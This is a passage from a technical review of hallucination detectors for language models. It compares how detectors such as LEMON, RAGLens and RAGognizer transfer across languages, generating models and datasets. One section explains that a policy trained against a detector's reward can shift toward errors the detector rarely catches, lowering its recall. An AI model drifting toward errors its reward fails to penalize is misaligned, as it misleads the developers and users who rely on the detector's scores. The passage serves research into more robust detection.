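Some of FRED's inserted errors look easy to spot. In an answer about the interest on a company's bonds, one edit adds a sentence saying that the money went to "confidential environmental initiatives", which looks out of place even without the report. Another changes the due date from September 2018 to August 2008, which a detector can catch only by checking the report. The trained Phi-4 did less well at correcting errors than at detecting them. Two of the three models that graded the corrected financial answers scored o3's higher, by 4 and 10 points, and the third scored Phi-4's higher by less than half a point. Tan and colleagues suggest that o3 is the better fact-checker but follows the required format less consistently. If so, some of Phi-4's lead in detection comes from formatting.

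Tan and colleagues also trained and tested Phi-4 on FAVA's general-interest data, but they did not test that detector on finance. *FRED* therefore shows that training on a subject works well for that subject, but not how well a general detector would work on finance. No comparable transfer test seems to exist for medical or legal answers, where errors can be especially harmful.

### New languages

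Rykov and colleagues report that detectors trained on PsiloQA generalize across its 14 languages and carry over to other benchmarks, and that fine-tuned encoders do best. These tests score spans. Kovács and colleagues give some figures for PsiloQA, using intersection-over-union as the measure of overlap:

| Detector | English | All 14 languages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, prompted with examples | 0.400 | 0.383 |
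| Rykov and colleagues' encoder | 0.707 | 0.623 |
| Kovács and colleagues' detector | 0.724 | 0.689 |

Kovács and colleagues' detector performs almost as well in other languages as in English, even though PsiloQA has many fewer examples in most of them. But it was trained on all 14 languages, so the results show that it can handle languages with relatively little training data, which is easier than handling a language it has never seen.

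The labels may also make the detector look more accurate than it is, because people checked GPT-4o's labels only in English. If GPT-4o misses certain errors in German, for example, a detector trained on its labels will miss them too, and the test will count those misses as correct.

### New generating models

A detector that reads only text can run on any model's answers, but it may not work equally well on all of them. Gunjal and colleagues trained a reward model for image descriptions on one model's errors, and it helped two other models. Wu and colleagues trained their reward models on T5-large's answers. A chatbot such as ChatGPT writes differently and makes different mistakes, so there is good reason to doubt that these reward models would work well on its answers. Wu and colleagues' experiments can't resolve this doubt because they used T5-large.

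Detectors that read a model's internal signals have a more basic problem, because those signals are arranged differently in each model. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with attention heads, which set how much weight each token gives to earlier ones. Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B both have 32 layers of 32 heads. For one hallucinated token, a measure of attention to the source was near its maximum at layer 30, head 13 in Llama but close to zero at the same position in Mistral. Across all 1,024 positions, the two models' values had a correlation of 0.04.

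LEMON is a neural network that reads attention patterns and gives the same result in whatever order the heads of a layer appear. It can therefore learn a pattern like "some head in this layer has stopped attending to the source" without depending on which head it is. Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on five language models and tested it on a sixth, rotating through all six. These are the average AUROC scores for tokens in RAGTruth's three tasks:

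| Detector | AUROC on the unseen model |
|---|---|
| Probe on hidden activations | 0.51 |
| LEMON without the rule about head order | 0.59 |
| Token probabilities, no training | 0.60 |
| LEMON with token probabilities only | 0.65 |
| LEMON | 0.69 |

An ordinary probe was useless on a new model, but LEMON was clearly better than chance. About half of LEMON's lead over raw token probabilities came from learning to interpret those probabilities rather than from attention. The scores were highest for the two Llama-2 models, at about 0.75, and were about 0.65 to 0.66 for the three models that RAGTruth does not cover. Qwen2.5-32B supplied the labels for those three, so label noise may have lowered the average.

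An AUROC of 0.69 is too low for penalizing individual tokens. If the scores of hallucinated and supported tokens are normally distributed with equal variance, a threshold that wrongly flags 10% of supported tokens would catch about 29% of hallucinated ones. With 5.6% of words hallucinated, as in RAGTruth, only about one in seven flagged tokens would be hallucinated.

Bar-Shalom and colleagues also ran the trained detectors on answers that ten other models gave from memory in Mu-SHROOM and PsiloQA. The average was 0.68, compared with 0.54 for token probabilities, so LEMON's performance barely dropped when the models, questions and setting all changed. Results for single models ranged from 0.55 to 0.79, but each is based on 100 answers or fewer.

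### The dispute over internal activations

LEMON's weak baselines are consistent with a pessimistic view of detectors that read activations. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (Dubanowska, Żelaszczyk et al., 2025) tested such detectors on whole responses and found that much of their apparent success on RAGTruth came from a shortcut. Llama-2-7B hallucinated in 86% of its business overviews but only 52% of its answers and 46% of its summaries. A detector can therefore score well across the three tasks by recognizing overviews, whose prompts contain a structured record.

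Dubanowska and colleagues showed this with a rule that flags every overview and nothing else. It had an AUROC of 0.71, close to the 0.73 to 0.75 of ReDeEP, a leading method that compares a model's use of the source with its use of stored knowledge. On the overviews alone, ReDeEP scored 0.40, worse than guessing. As they point out, the problem is how researchers report the scores, not RAGTruth itself, since Niu and colleagues gave results for each task.

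Evaluating each task separately still leaves a shortcut, because RAGTruth's six models also differ greatly in how often they hallucinate. In question answering, ranking answers only by which model wrote them would give an AUROC of about 0.73, so a test that mixes the models' answers should compare detectors with that figure as well as with the chance level of 0.5.

Dubanowska and colleagues then moved detectors from RAGTruth to SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, where five methods scored between 0.48 and 0.55. ReDeEP has no trained classifier, but its settings need tuning. It scored 0.62 on another dataset, Dolly, when its settings were tuned on Dolly, but 0.50 when they were tuned on RAGTruth.

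Deng, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond In-Domain Detection*, accept that trained probes transfer badly and look for a signal that varies less between datasets. They continue the conversation after an answer for up to 20 turns, and a probe scores each reply. Their measure, SpikeScore, is the largest value of

|score of next reply − 2 × score of this reply + score of previous reply|

Three replies with probe scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 give a SpikeScore of 1.3, while scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.3 give 0.1. On datasets that the probe was not trained on, hallucinated answers had an average SpikeScore more than twice that of correct ones, apparently because the model contradicts itself more after a wrong first answer. Deng and colleagues report that SpikeScore transfers better than earlier detectors across six question-answering and mathematics datasets. Using it as a reward would require generating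 up to 20 replies for each sampled answer, and the score would not identify which words are wrong.

Xiong, He and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Faithful Retrieval-Augmented Generation with Sparse Autoencoders*, are more optimistic. Their detector, RAGLens, uses a sparse autoencoder, a network that re-expresses activations as a large set of features of which only a few are active at once. One feature, for example, responds to numbers and times that the source does not support. RAGLens records each feature's highest value anywhere in the response, keeps the most informative features and combines them into one score. These are its AUROC scores for whole responses, using Llama-2-7B's features:

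| Trained on | Tested on RAGTruth | Tested on AggreFact | Tested on TofuEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| AggreFact | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.61 |
| TofuEval | 0.77 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The detector trained on RAGTruth lost little performance on AggreFact and TofuEval, but both contain summaries labeled for faithfulness, and summarization is one of RAGTruth's tasks. The articles and generating models changed, while the task and the meaning of "hallucination" stayed much the same. SQuAD is less similar to RAGTruth. When trained on AggreFact and tested on RAGTruth, RAGLens did no better than the detectors in the pessimistic study.

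Xiong and colleagues attribute RAGTruth's advantage as training data to its variety of tasks. TofuEval is evidence against this explanation, because it covers only one task and a detector trained on it still scored 0.77 on RAGTruth. That score may be inflated because it was calculated over RAGTruth's three tasks together. A detector that happened to give overviews higher scores would benefit from the shortcut that Dubanowska and colleagues found.

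The two studies disagree most directly on transfer between RAGTruth's own tasks, where the shortcut can't help because each test contains only one task. Both used Llama-2-7B. Each cell gives the AUROC of RAGLens and then that of the pessimistic study's logistic regression:

| Trained on | Question answering | Summaries | Data-to-text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | 0.88 / 0.57 | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.66 / 0.51 |
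| Summaries | 0.83 / 0.53 | 0.82 / 0.60 | 0.64 / 0.51 |
| Data-to-text | 0.66 / 0.56 | 0.54 / 0.45 | 0.85 / 0.56 |

The logistic regression performed poorly even on the task it was trained on, so its performance could not fall much on other tasks. For this test, Dubanowska and colleagues used activations from the layer that scored best on the three tasks together, which may have favored a layer that is good at recognizing the task. RAGLens performed much better on the task it was trained on. It transferred well between answers and summaries but poorly to and from the overviews.

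The baselines also make the two papers seem to disagree more than they do. Xiong and colleagues compare RAGLens's performance on new datasets with the same model's verdicts when prompted, which were close to guessing (0.48 to 0.57), so even a slightly better detector would look successful. They did not compare RAGLens on new datasets with a detector that reads only text, such as LettuceDetect.

Together, the results suggest that transfer from activations depends on how close the new setting is, and that a score on one related dataset is weak evidence of performance on a distant one. They don't support the claim that such transfer is impossible. Dubanowska and colleagues recommend comparing every detector with simple rules and linear probes, testing it on a dataset not used for training or tuning, and using RAGTruth's span labels to check whether it locates the hallucinated words. RAGLens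 follows only some of these recommendations.

### RAGognizer on other datasets

Ridder and colleagues come closer to meeting them, with token-level tests on several question-answering datasets. Their detector, RAGognizer, is the detection head that they train together with a language model. In these tests, Qwen3-4B reads answers that other models wrote, so RAGognizer does not need access to the model that wrote them. These are the AUROC scores for tokens:

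| Detector | Trained on | RAGTruth answers | RAGognize | HDM-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large | RAGTruth | 0.96 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe | Facts checked on the web | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.76 |
| RAGognizer | RAGognize | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.77 |

RAGognizer, trained on RAGognize, lost only three points on RAGTruth's answers, while LettuceDetect, trained on RAGTruth, fell from 0.96 to 0.61 on RAGognize. LettuceDetect is about a tenth of RAGognizer's size, which may explain part of the difference. The datasets also define errors differently. Half of RAGognize's prompts lack the needed passage, and the dataset seems to count some wrong refusals as hallucinations, whereas RAGTruth's annotators left refusals unmarked. A detector that learned to leave refusals unmarked would lose points on RAGognize even if it read every passage correctly.

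HDM-Bench, a set of naturally occurring errors, was harder for RAGognizer, which scored 0.77, almost the same as Obeso and colleagues' probe. At the response level, RAGognizer led on RAGognize, but the probe led on HDM-Bench (0.76 to 0.73) and on HaluEval's questions (0.95 to 0.90). All the tests involve question answering, so they don't show whether RAGognizer could check a summary or a business overview.

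Ridder and colleagues also tested what happens when a detector trained to compare answers with a source has no source. They used questions about well-known subjects and scored whole responses:

| Detector | Passage contradicts what the model knows | Passage agrees | No passage |
|---|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, large | 0.94 | 0.97 | 0.31 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 0.95 | 0.98 | 0.68 |
| Obeso and colleagues' probe | 0.85 | 0.97 | 0.72 |
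| RAGognizer | 0.94 | 0.96 | 0.69 |

LettuceDetect was as good as the others when it had a passage, but without one it usually gave true answers higher hallucination scores than false ones. The probe, which was trained on facts checked on the web, did best when there was no passage and worst when the passage contradicted what the model had learned in training. A developer therefore can't assume that a detector trained for faithfulness will work as a reward for factuality, even if it performs well on every dataset that supplies a source.

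### Why a reward needs better transfer than a monitor

A detector used as a monitor checks the answers of a fixed model, so the developer can have people label a sample, measure how often the detector is wrong, and rely on that figure until the model or its users change. Using the detector as a reward changes the model, and therefore the answers the detector has to judge.

Suppose a detector catches 90% of wrong dates but only 20% of guesses stated as fact. At first, wrong dates are by far the more common error. Training then removes most of them, while the guesses, which rarely cost the policy anything, become twice as common:

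| | Wrong dates (caught) | Guesses stated as fact (caught) | All errors (caught) | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 100 (90) | 10 (2) | 110 (92) | 84% |
| After training | 10 (9) | 20 (4) | 30 (13) | 43% |

The detector still catches each kind of error as well as before, but its overall recall has halved because the mix of errors has changed. The policy makes 73% fewer errors, although the detector flags 86% fewer. Most of the errors left for further training to correct are ones the reward hardly penalizes. A detector with the same weaknesses, used only for monitoring, would have kept its recall of 84%.

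A real detector can also get worse at catching each kind of error, because the policy may start to write in ways the detector's training data never covered. The poor result on code shows how badly a detector can do when correct text looks different from the text it was trained on. Penalizing the policy for drifting from the starting model slows this change but does not prevent it.

HARPO combined several of these changes. Its reward model was trained on text from six 2023 models, then scored the outputs of Qwen policies during their training. Those outputs included creative writing, which is quite unlike RAGTruth's texts. The test on business overviews is encouraging, but those overviews came from the same six models. The Huawei team did not check the reward model against human labels on a Qwen policy's answers, before or after the policy's training.

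The other transfer tests also don't use answers from a policy trained against the detector, so they probably overstate how well a detector would hold up as a reward. Researchers can address this by having people label some of the policy's answers at several points in training and comparing the detector's recall and false alarms each time. These labels can also improve the detector. Bar-Shalom and colleagues found that a small number of labelled examples from a new model raised LEMON's score on that model.

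### What training on a mixture fixes

Training on a mix of datasets helps with the kinds of text in the mix. Kovács and colleagues trained a detector on their own data together with RAGTruth and PsiloQA. It handled code far better than LettuceDetect and still had the best reported overlap on PsiloQA.

On RAGTruth, the detector's span-F1 was 57.4, slightly below the 58.9 of LettuceDetect-large, which was trained on RAGTruth alone. Its response-level F1 was slightly higher, at 81.8 against 79.2. The encoder trained on the mixture had a span-F1 of 52.8, a little below the smaller LettuceDetect's 55.4. A developer with several products can therefore probably use one detector for all of them.

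It is much less certain whether a mixture helps with a kind of text that it leaves out. The direct test would be to train a detector on all but one of the sources and test it on the missing one, which Kovács and colleagues did not do. The mixture also has about 145,000 training examples, roughly ten times as many as RAGTruth, so some of the improvement that seems to come from variety could come from having more data.

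Detectors don't always need varied training data to work in a new setting. RAGognizer was trained on a single task and still did well on RAGTruth's answers. LEMON beat its baselines even when Bar-Shalom and colleagues trained it on one language model and tested it on five others. In both cases, the test setting resembled the training setting in other ways.

Adding examples of the policy's own task is the better-tested approach, and it may not take many. In *FRED*, Phi-4 reached an F1 of 96.7 after training on 8,000 financial examples and 97.5 after 36,000. The smaller Phi-4-mini gained more from the extra data, rising from 83.8 to 88.3. But the errors in those examples were inserted, and a detector may need more examples to learn a policy's natural errors.
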